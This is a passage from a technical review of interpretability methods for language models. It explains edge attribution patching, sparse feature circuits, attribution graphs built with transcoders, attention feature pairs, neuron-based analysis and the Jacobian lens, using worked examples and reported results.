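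In the original 2025 results, EAP-IG-inputs did best on average, though plain edge attribution patching was often close. On the indirect-object task, both methods had a CMD of 0.03 in GPT-2 small, but in Qwen2.5-0.5B the scores were 0.02 with integrated gradients and 0.15 without. Random circuits scored above 0.7. Actually patching every edge gave 0.02 in GPT-2 small, but in Qwen it gave 0.49, far worse than either approximation. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for this slow method, which may explain part of the gap. They also note that removing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

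Later entries improved on these scores, but the ranking of methods remained unsettled. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, combining several methods gave the best CPR, and discarding edges whose scores changed sign between samples of the data gave especially good CMD. Arora and colleagues entered RelP on Llama 3.1 8B, where it had the best or joint-best CMD on three of five tasks but did worse than plain edge attribution patching on the other two. RelP's average CMD of 0.08 was better than the 0.10 for EAP-IG-inputs but the same as that of plain edge attribution patching. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, recommends EAP-IG as its default and classes RelP as a research method.

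CPR is the less trustworthy of the two scores because it has no upper limit. One combined method scored 2.43 on GPT-2 small, so its circuits favoured the right answer, on average, more than twice as strongly as the full model. A circuit can do this by omitting components that oppose the answer, such as the negative name movers. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) found that most of the CPR lead of a newer method, Matryoshka Attribution, came from overshooting the full model in this way.

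There is also evidence that EAP-IG does poorly at finding small circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared EAP-IG circuits with ACDC circuits that had the same number of edges. In the four larger models it tested, the EAP-IG circuits kept only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while the ACDC circuits kept 79% to 99%. MIB could easily miss a failure like this, because its scores average over sizes up to the whole model, and circuits with fewer than 5% of the edges make up only about a twentieth of that range. Small circuits matter most for a trace meant to reveal a few intermediate variables. Gradients are therefore best for making a shortlist, which the researcher then tests by real patching.

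### From components to describable features

In 2024, Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced *sparse feature circuits*, which trace an output to sparse-autoencoder features instead of heads and neurons. The autoencoder divides an activation vector $x$ into

$$x = b + \sum_i z_i v_i + \varepsilon$$

where $b$ is a constant, $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $v_i$ is its direction, and $\varepsilon$ is the error term, the part of $x$ that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. If $g$ is the gradient of the metric at $x$, the score for feature $i$ is $(z'_i - z_i)\, v_i \cdot g$, and the score for the error term is $(\varepsilon' - \varepsilon) \cdot g$. Together these add up to $(x' - x) \cdot g$, the ordinary attribution-patching score for the whole vector. The features divide the same total among units that a person may be able to describe, plus a remainder that has no description.

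Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients to get more accurate scores. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repeated part of the work with RelP on Pythia-70M. They used sentences that begin "The athlete that the managers" and compared the probabilities of "likes" and "like". RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from ten-step integrated gradients. Around 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. The gap may partly come from how the researchers defined a neuron, because Arora and colleagues found that neurons do much better when measured before the MLP layer mixes them.

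Removing the error terms in the residual stream severely damaged performance, so the features did not capture everything the model used. Features are also not always better units than the dimensions of the original vector for locating a variable that someone has already named. When Mueller and colleagues tried to locate the carried digit in two-digit addition in Llama 3.1, swapping selected features had the predicted effect 38% of the time, compared with 47% for selected dimensions.

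Features do have one advantage for finding unexpected variables. Nearly all of them are zero at any given moment, so zero is a natural baseline for a feature's absence. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) scores each feature by averaging gradients between zero and the feature's actual value. This measures the feature's whole contribution, not just the part that differs between two prompts. In the earlier example of Merkel and Biden, such a score could pick up a feature indicating that the answer should be a country.

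## How does an attribution graph turn one answer into a chain of steps?

A feature's attribution score estimates how much the feature affects the output, but it doesn't show which other features activated it or pass on its effect. An *attribution graph* shows these links for a single prompt. Its nodes include the features active on that prompt, and its edges are the direct effects of nodes on each other and on the output. A researcher can follow these edges from the answer back to the words that led to it. Unlike patching, the method doesn't need a contrasting prompt.

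*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the version of the attribution graph that later work has built on. The paper comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small 18-layer research model. The main obstacle is the MLP layers. A feature in layer 3 can affect a feature in layer 10 through thousands of neurons in between, and each neuron's response depends on everything else it receives, so no fixed number describes the effect of one feature on another. *Circuit Tracing* avoids this problem by replacing the MLP layers with a simpler network and holding the model's other nonlinear parts fixed.

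### Replacing the MLP layers

A *transcoder* is structured like a sparse autoencoder, but researchers train it to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so its features stand in for the layer's computation, not just its result. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.

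Let $x^{\ell}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$. The encoder computes the activations of that layer's features:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big)$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}$ is the direction that one feature reads. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero, which switches most features off. The decoder then estimates the MLP output $y^{\ell}$ from the features of this layer and all earlier ones:

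$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$

Training minimises the sum of two losses:

$$\sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\!\big(c\, \|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\, a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

The first loss is the squared error in the estimated outputs. The second penalises active features, and the researcher chooses $\lambda$ and $c$. This loss multiplies each activation by the combined length of the feature's decoder vectors. Without that factor, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the vectors. Because tanh levels off at 1, strengthening an already strong activation barely increases the penalty, so the penalty mainly limits how many features are active.

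The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. The largest for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, 88 of which are active per token, and an error of 11.5%.

### An exact copy of one run

The *replacement model* is the original model with every MLP output swapped for the transcoder's estimate. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on tokens that the original 18-layer model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easy ones. With the largest transcoder, the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's in 50% of cases. Errors build up from layer to layer because each layer's features are computed from a residual stream that already contains earlier errors, a kind of input that never occurred in training.

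A model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so the researchers build a *local replacement model* for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, then fix all attention weights and normalisation factors at the values from that run. They also correct the transcoder's estimate of each MLP output by adding the difference between the actual output and the estimate. These corrections appear in the graph as *error nodes*.

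The local replacement model now reproduces every activation and logit of the original run exactly. This is no evidence that the features are good, since a transcoder with random features would also match exactly, with larger corrections. Ameisen and colleagues compare the model to an approximation of a curve near one point, which is exact at that point but can diverge from the curve elsewhere. A harder test is whether the model still behaves like the original after an intervention. They call this *mechanistic faithfulness* and found that it declines over the layers after the intervention.

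### What an edge measures

The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the likeliest output tokens. Each feature node belongs to one token position, so a feature that is active on two words appears twice. For a feature $s$ that feeds a node $t$, the edge weight is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the feature's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is how much the input to $t$ changes per unit of that activation. The weight $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct routes from the directions that $s$ writes to the direction that $t$ reads, both along the residual stream and through attention heads. Routes through another feature appear in the graph as separate edges.

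Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and connects with a weight of 0.4 to a "say Austin" feature, which raises the logit for "Austin". The edge between the two features then has a value of 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. If all other edges into "say Austin" add up to 0.8, its total input is 2.0, and its activation is also 2.0 as long as its threshold is lower than that.

Computing the edges takes one backward pass for each target node. The pass starts from the node's input direction and blocks the gradient at MLP outputs, attention weights and normalisation factors. In attribution patching, gradients give only rough estimates because the network between a component and the output is nonlinear. In the local replacement model they are exact, because all the remaining computation between two features is linear. Inaccuracy comes instead from the error nodes, the fixed attention weights, and any difference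 between how the transcoder and the MLP layers reach the same output.

Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate the method on the name of an invented organisation. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". The graph has paths to this output from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". For example, features for "Digital" feed features that promote an acronym with D in the right place, and these feed a "say DAG" feature and the logit for "DAG". Other features represent being in the middle of an acronym that begins with N. To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of groups of features in the original model. Reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features that promote "DA", as the graph predicted. "National" had almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph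 doesn't cover.

### How much each node matters

Edges measure only direct effects, so a feature that acts through several others can look unimportant. To measure a node's importance, Ameisen and colleagues add up its effects along all paths. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. This gives a matrix $A$ with a row for each target and a column for each source. $A^2$ then contains the strength of all two-step paths, $A^3$ of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence is

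$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The table shows a small invented graph for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The edges are already rescaled.

| Node | Edges into it | Influence on the "Austin" logit |
|---|---|---|
| "Austin" logit | say Austin 0.5, Texas 0.2, say a capital 0.1, Dallas 0.1, error 0.1 | – |
| "say Austin" | Texas 0.5, say a capital 0.3, error 0.2 | 0.5 |
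| "Texas" | Dallas 0.9, error 0.1 | 0.45 |
| "say a capital" | capital 1.0 | 0.25 |
| "Dallas" (token) | none | 0.505 |
| "capital" (token) | none | 0.25 |
| All error nodes | none | 0.245 |

The direct edge from "Texas" to the logit has a weight of 0.2. The path through "say Austin" adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the total influence of "Texas" is 0.45. The error nodes contribute 0.1 directly, 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 through "say Austin", and 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045 through "Texas", for a total of 0.245.

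All influence in the graph starts at either a token or an error node, so their shares add up to 1. The tokens' share is the *replacement score*, here 0.755. It counts only unbroken paths from the prompt to the output. The *completeness score* is less strict: it is the average share of each node's input that doesn't come directly from errors, with more weight on influential nodes. It is about 0.89 here if the logit has a weight of 1 and each feature is weighted by its influence.

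In one example graph, the 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". The graph's completeness score is 0.80 and its replacement score is 0.61, so 39% of the influence starts at error nodes. Both scores treat positive and negative effects alike, so a feature that lowers the logit for "Austin" can have as much influence as one that raises it, and two paths that cancel each other out both count in full.

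Since error nodes have no inputs, the trace stops wherever it reaches one. For example, Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software, written in scrambled letters and erratic capitals, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal features back to what had activated them. A transcoder is most likely to fail on strange prompts like this one, because they look so unlike its training data. An error node shows that something is missing and how much it matters, but not what the missing part represents.

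### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To reduce it, Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones, which together account for about 80% of the total. They then do the same for the edges between those nodes, with a cutoff of 98%. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. When they tried several node cutoffs on an acronym prompt, and counted the discarded nodes as errors, completeness fell as the graph shrank:

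| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

For long prompts, building the full graph takes too much computation, so the researchers start at the output and compute the inputs of only the most influential nodes found so far. They treat the unexplored nodes as errors.

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, many with similar roles. In the acronym example, three features respond to "digital" in different spellings and contexts, but on this prompt it matters only that the word starts with D. A researcher can combine them into a *supernode*, a group of related features treated as one step. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no single rule worked in every case, so they did it by hand.

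The researchers need supernodes partly because features are often narrower than their labels suggest. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a "say during" feature active on all of them, but each feature they found was active on only some. Larger transcoders tend to have even narrower features. Labels can also be wrong. For example, a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 initially looked like a feature for sums that end in 5, because the texts that activated it were usually followed by such a sum.

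The diagrams in published case studies are simpler than the pruned graphs. They leave out features that the researchers consider necessary but dull, such as one for "this is a math problem", and Ameisen and colleagues don't measure how much of the behaviour the diagrams explain. Somebody who already had an explanation in mind chose what went into each diagram, so a search for unexpected variables should go back to the pruned graph.

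Each graph also applies to only one prompt. The part of the connection between two features that runs directly through the residual stream is the same on every prompt, so in principle one could map all such connections at once. But millions of features share the stream, and many pairs have large weights even though they are never active together. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a "say a game name" feature, many had nothing to do with games. Weighting the connections by how often both features are active removed much of this interference. This weighting also hides inhibition, because a feature that always suppresses another is never active alongside it.

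### What fixed attention hides

The graph includes the information that attention heads move between tokens, but not why they attend to one token rather than another. For some prompts, that reason is the whole explanation. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from features on the earlier "Sally" to the output, so it shows only that the model copied the name. The earlier account of induction heads explained why they attend to that name. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could be seen as a step backwards here.

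The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, where option B is 1945. According to the graph, Haiku answers "B" because of features on and just after the letter B in the list of options. Whatever identified 1945 as correct acted by directing attention, so it isn't in the graph. Investigating by hand, the researchers found three features that the trace had missed. These intermediate variables are active on correct answers, and interventions showed that they mattered.

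Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part. A head's attention score depends on the residual stream at two positions, the *query* position, where the head writes its result, and the *key* position, which it might read from. Before softmax, and leaving aside adjustments for position, the score is

$$\text{score} = x_q^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, x_k$$

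where $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix for each head. If a sparse autoencoder splits both vectors into features, a constant and an error, multiplying out the product gives one term for each pair. For feature $i$ at the query position and feature $j$ at the key position, with activations $a_i$ and $a_j$ and directions $v_i$ and $v_j$, the term is

$$a_i\, a_j\; v_i^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, v_j$$

If the activations are 2 and 3 and the remaining product is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. Sorting the pairs by contribution shows which ones led the head to attend to that token.

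A researcher also needs to know which heads carried a given edge. In the original graphs, an edge can span many layers, and the number of possible routes through the heads grows exponentially with the number of layers. Kamath and colleagues therefore replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer and splits into a contribution from each head. Two alternatives that kept a transcoder-like design accumulated so much error that error nodes dominated the graphs. However, with the sparse autoencoders, edges through the MLP layers are no longer linear, so they again depend on gradients that may hold only for the prompt being studied.

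This method explains the "Aunt Sally" prompt in two stages. At the first "Sally", some heads attend from a first name back to a title such as "Aunt", which helps mark "Sally" as an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names, and specifically to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the features for the name of an aunt or uncle from these heads' input at "Sally", the model predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". They had to remove the features in 3% to 10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many were enough when they held the attention of the other heads fixed. This suggests that other heads had been compensating, much like the backup heads in GPT-2 small. It is mildly surprising that the model uses a more meaningful category, because the basic account of induction needs only a record that "Aunt" came before "Sally".

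On the multiple-choice question, the analysis confirmed the researchers' suspicion that the relevant heads tend to attend to tokens marked as a correct answer, and more so when the text requires a choice between options. It also supported an earlier guess that, in the French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit" ("small"), features for "opposite" at the query position help steer the heads that turn "small" into "large". Suppressing those features made the model predict words close in meaning to "petit" instead.

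Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, used feature pairs to study a question that nobody had already answered. They gave 129 two-option questions to Haiku, which answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user had harmful intentions, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Harm-detecting features at the key position and refusal features at the query position together lowered the attention on the correct option. Steering against one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

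Feature pairs explain a head's score for a token but not the final attention weight, because softmax makes the tokens compete. A token can receive most of the attention simply because the others scored badly. Kamath and colleagues can list the scores for every position, including negative contributions, but they have no automatic way to pick out the ones that matter. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) takes a different approach, training separate transcoders for the MLP layers, for the query and key part of attention, and for the part of attention that determines what gets copied, to replace all of GPT-2's layers with features.

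### Transcoder features or plain neurons?

The choice of units affects the length of the chain and what can appear in it. The simplest alternative to a cross-layer transcoder is a separate transcoder for each layer. In the "telephone" example, switching to per-layer transcoders lowers the completeness score only slightly, from 0.80 to 0.78, but lowers the replacement score from 0.61 to 0.37. On an analogy prompt about capitals, it also lengthened the average path from prompt to output from 2.3 steps to 3.7.

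Much of the extra length is repetition. Vectors in the residual stream tend to grow from layer to layer, so a model has to keep amplifying a piece of information to stop newer information from drowning it out. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph includes a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduces these to features in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read and leaves fewer places where one missing feature can break the chain. But shortening the path can also remove real steps. The per-layer graph shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, and the cross-layer graph doesn't. If this reinforcement also happens in the original model, the shorter chain is wrong about how the model gets to Denmark.

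Using neurons instead of features would avoid the need for a dictionary. But when Ameisen and colleagues compared their features with neurons, setting every neuron activation below a threshold to zero, both types of transcoder did much better than the neurons. Arora and colleagues later found that about a hundred neurons can control subject–verb agreement, which made neurons look more promising, and in late 2026 several researchers argued for returning to them.

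*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, makes the most sweeping case that neurons are less muddled than they appear. Cammarata helped find the image-recognition circuit that first popularised superposition, in which a car feature seemed to be stored across unrelated dog neurons. The essay calls that interpretation a mistake, because nothing later in the network uses the combination. It argues that most of the apparent muddle arises when a neuron expands from one meaning to nearby ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself".

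Cammarata treats the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of these sides have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the audits behind these estimates preliminary and notes that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

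In November, Cammarata's colleagues reported more systematic measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token to only a few of its many small MLP blocks, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and from the description alone another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, though the comparison with random text made this task fairly easy. In a harder test, replacing a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description repaired 73% of the repairable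 damage from switching the neuron off.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. It found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output is the same each time, even though the texts that activate it seem unrelated. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, though most of them represented something related to it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

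These findings don't guarantee a short graph. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counts how many neurons 23 open models need for each token under the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss. Larger models need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. From the smallest to the largest version of Google's Gemma 3, the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000, while the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. The analysis also notes that Tigges and colleagues left untouched one expert that processes every token. Including its neurons raises the share kept under their rule from about 8% to about 18%.

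Haiku's 235 active features per token look far more manageable, but they leave a fifth of the MLP output unexplained, whereas the neuron counts are how many neurons it takes to keep predictions nearly unchanged. Neither figure measures how many units a particular answer depends on, which determines the size of a graph. Arora and colleagues' count of a hundred neurons for subject–verb agreement is encouraging, though that is a narrow task.

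Neurons are useful for finding unexpected variables because they are part of the model, so there is no dictionary to leave anything out and no reconstruction error. But a concept spread over many neurons has no node of its own until someone recognises the group. Researchers remain divided on neurons. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still describe them as polysemantic, with each one contributing to several features of the computation depending on context. Anthropic's interpretability team has also become less focused on breaking models down completely into understandable parts. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, it now prioritises research that could help with AI safety immediately or within about 18 months.

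### Open tools and image models

Researchers outside Anthropic can build attribution graphs with Circuit-Tracer, an open-source library, and explore features and graphs on the website Neuronpedia. Training the transcoder takes the most computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on a single H100, a high-end AI chip, would take about 210 hours for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and about 3,800 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. Draye, Palit and colleagues released software that covers the process from training to graphs, described in *CLT-Forge* (2026). They used it to train a transcoder with about a million features for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and the Llama model, although scores from different models and prompts aren't directly comparable.

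The method also works on image generators that turn noise into a picture over several steps. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained transcoders for one such model, FLUX.1, with the current step as an extra input. Each graph explains one feature at one step, not the whole image. In blind tests, changing features chosen from a graph overrode the model's default colour for an object more often than changing the target feature alone.

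## Can gradients averaged over many texts reveal unspoken intermediate concepts?

The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, turns an activation into a ranked list of words. It scores each word by how strongly the activation would push the model, on average over many texts, to say that word now or later. An attribution graph explains one output on one prompt and usually requires training a dictionary of features first, but the J-lens needs neither a dictionary nor a chosen output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced the method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compare what it finds to the "global workspace" of a theory of consciousness, and Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) discuss that comparison in invited commentaries.

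### Averaging the gradient

Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. A small change to this vector affects the later layers and, through attention, later positions. The *Jacobian* is the matrix of derivatives that describes the resulting change in the final residual stream at a position $t'$. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over pairs of positions, with $t'$ at or after $t$, and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

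$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}} \left[ \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \right]$$

This gives one matrix per layer. To read an activation, they multiply it by the matrix, then apply the model's own normalisation and its unembedding matrix $W_U$, which converts the final residual stream into logits:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

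Apart from a rescaling, each token's score is the dot product of the activation with that token's row of $W_U J_\ell$. These rows are the *J-lens vectors*, one direction per token at each layer.

Averaging is necessary because the gradient on a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with the concept's use in that prompt. Suppose that slightly strengthening a "spider" direction raises the logit for "spider" by 1 in each of ten texts. In each text it also raises the logit for one other word by 3, such as "8" in a question about legs or "web" in a description of a garden. The other word scores higher in any single text, but if it is a different word each time, the average is 1 for "spider" and 0.3 for each of the others.

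Computing the matrices takes one backward pass per dimension of the residual stream for each prompt, but this only has to be done once per model. Reading an activation then takes one matrix multiplication. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, note that the released code differs slightly from the formula. It skips the first 16 positions, where activations are atypical, and sums the effects on later positions instead of averaging them. For prompts of equal length, summing over all pairs of positions instead of averaging changes the result only by a constant factor, which the normalisation removes.

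### Why better predictions can hide the steps

The J-lens refines an older method, the *logit lens*, which applies $W_U$ directly to an intermediate activation. This is the same as setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix. The logit lens assumes that a concept has the same direction in an intermediate layer as at the output, which is roughly true in late layers but not in early ones.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) corrected for this in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* by training a linear map plus a constant for each layer, so that the readout matches the model's final prediction. Their *tuned lens* predicts the output better than the logit lens, but this makes it worse at showing intermediate steps. On a question whose answer was the colour of Mars, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers of Sonnet 4.5. The logit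 lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but gave only meaningless fragments in the first 58% of the layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model, before either of the other two showed "Mars".

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts, each requiring a known concept that was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens recovered these concepts best on all six, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step factual questions and on passages that evoke an unnamed idea. The tuned lens came last. Removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept in two-step questions changed the model's output about twice as much as removing either other lens's direction. The tuned lens was best at predicting the next token, however, and the J-lens was worse at this than the logit lens through most of the network.

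Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who proposed attribution patching, explains the reversal in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), an invited review on the forum LessWrong. The tuned lens is a form of regression, so it learns whatever tends to follow from an activation, including conclusions that later layers have yet to compute. A Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to trigger that later computation. Nanda also notes that J-lens variants restricted to a single position only slightly outperform the logit lens, so most of the measured gain comes from counting effects on later tokens. After "Michael Jordan", for example, "basketball" is an unlikely next word but a likely one later in the sentence.

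There is disagreement about how much the J-lens adds to the logit lens in practice. Gurnee and colleagues say that the logit lens captures much of the same structure, a concession that the writer Erik Hoel uses against them, according to *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* (2026). *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports a small test on the open model Minerva-7B. The J-lens alone detected an answer that the model knew but didn't give in four cases, and the logit lens alone did so in none. Four cases are too few to rule out chance (p = 0.125).

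### Swapping one concept for another

A word in the readout is a hypothesis about what the model is using. To test it, Gurnee and colleagues exchange the word for another inside the activation. Let $v_s$ and $v_t$ be the J-lens vectors for the source and target words, and let $V = [v_s\; v_t]$ be the matrix with these two columns. The activation's coordinates along them are $c = V^{\dagger} h$, where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. This accounts for the overlap between the two vectors. If $\sigma$ swaps the two coordinates, the new activation is

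$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

Suppose the coordinates are 3 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant". The swap subtracts 2.5 times the spider vector and adds 2.5 times the ant vector, leaving everything outside the plane of those two vectors unchanged. On a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the swap changed Sonnet's answer from 8 to 6. Unlike ordinary activation patching, the swap needs no second prompt to supply the new value.

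The J-lens falls between backward tracing and unsupervised search. Like a trace, it follows gradients back from outputs, but it starts from everything the model might say across many texts rather than from one chosen answer. Like unsupervised search, it doesn't require anyone to name a target concept. The candidates are words in the model's vocabulary, so nobody has to work out a feature's meaning from examples. But a word can rank highly without affecting the output on the current prompt, so only an intervention such as the swap can show that the word names an intermediate variable.

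### What the lens does not reach

Gurnee and colleagues showed this gap using short passages whose language was not named. In one example, the passage was in Spanish, and they swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the accompanying question. When asked which language the passage was in, the model now answered "French". When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour". But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and still detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish.

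The same pattern held across eight passages. The language's name appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks, but swapping it had an effect only when the model had to report the language or infer something else from it. The swap didn't change the passage, so the model could still use the original Spanish when continuing the text. But it could also have used the Spanish in the tasks where its answers changed, so this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

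Sometimes a variable the model uses doesn't appear in the lens. To continue text with fixed-width lines, a model must track how many characters each line holds. On one such passage, Sonnet broke its lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked how long the lines were, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared at twenty positions. When asked for the first letter of that number, it answered just "F", but numbers appeared at even more positions.

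Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed these answers to "65" and "S", but left the line breaks where they were. Results were similar across eleven passages. The J-lens shows the count only when the model is going to report it or compute something else from it. A trace from the line break could in principle find the count, because the line break depends on it.

This also happens with grammar. When the next word had to be an adjective, the model produced one without "adjective" appearing in the lens. The label appeared only when the model was asked for the part of speech.

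The lens captures only a small part of each activation. The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so some combination of J-lens vectors can rebuild any activation. To measure the part the lens captures, Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few vectors, usually no more than 25, each with a positive weight. The resulting component never explains more than 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions explain.

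Yet this small component has a large effect on the model's answers. In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They had built a vector for each item from the model's activations when it was asked about that item, and split the vector into its lens component and the remainder. The lens component held about 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it alone for another item's put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size, did so in 5%. Some advantage in verbal reports is expected, since the lens is built from effects on words.

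A broader test removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. This barely affected sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions or finding answers in a text, but performance on translation, summarisation and multi-step reasoning fell well below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Performance on maths problems dropped much less when the model could write out its steps, which suggests that writing them down partly replaces holding them internally.

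### Finding variables but not algorithms

Nanda's main reservation is that the J-lens finds the variables a model stores but not the algorithm that computes them. On the spider question, it shows that the model represents a spider, but not which components combined "spins" and "webs" to identify one. An attribution graph is meant to show both. Researchers can learn something about the algorithm from the order in which words appear across layers, or by swapping words, but the lens itself contains no links between variables.

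Nanda still finds the evidence convincing that models keep some intermediate variables in a shared format that many components can read. Two junior colleagues, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, helped test the method on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, averaging over 25 prompts. They reproduced the findings on foreign-language prompts and misspelled words, and had moderate success with prompts telling the model to hold a concept in mind. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, and Nanda says the cause could be experimenter error or a weaker model.

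On two-step factual questions, swapping the intermediate concept worked, but swapping the answer always worked better. The vectors for "France" and "Paris" may overlap so much that swapping either partly swaps the other. If so, a successful swap doesn't prove that the model went through France to reach Paris. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. In Sonnet, swaps of the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answer, which is hard to explain by overlap alone.

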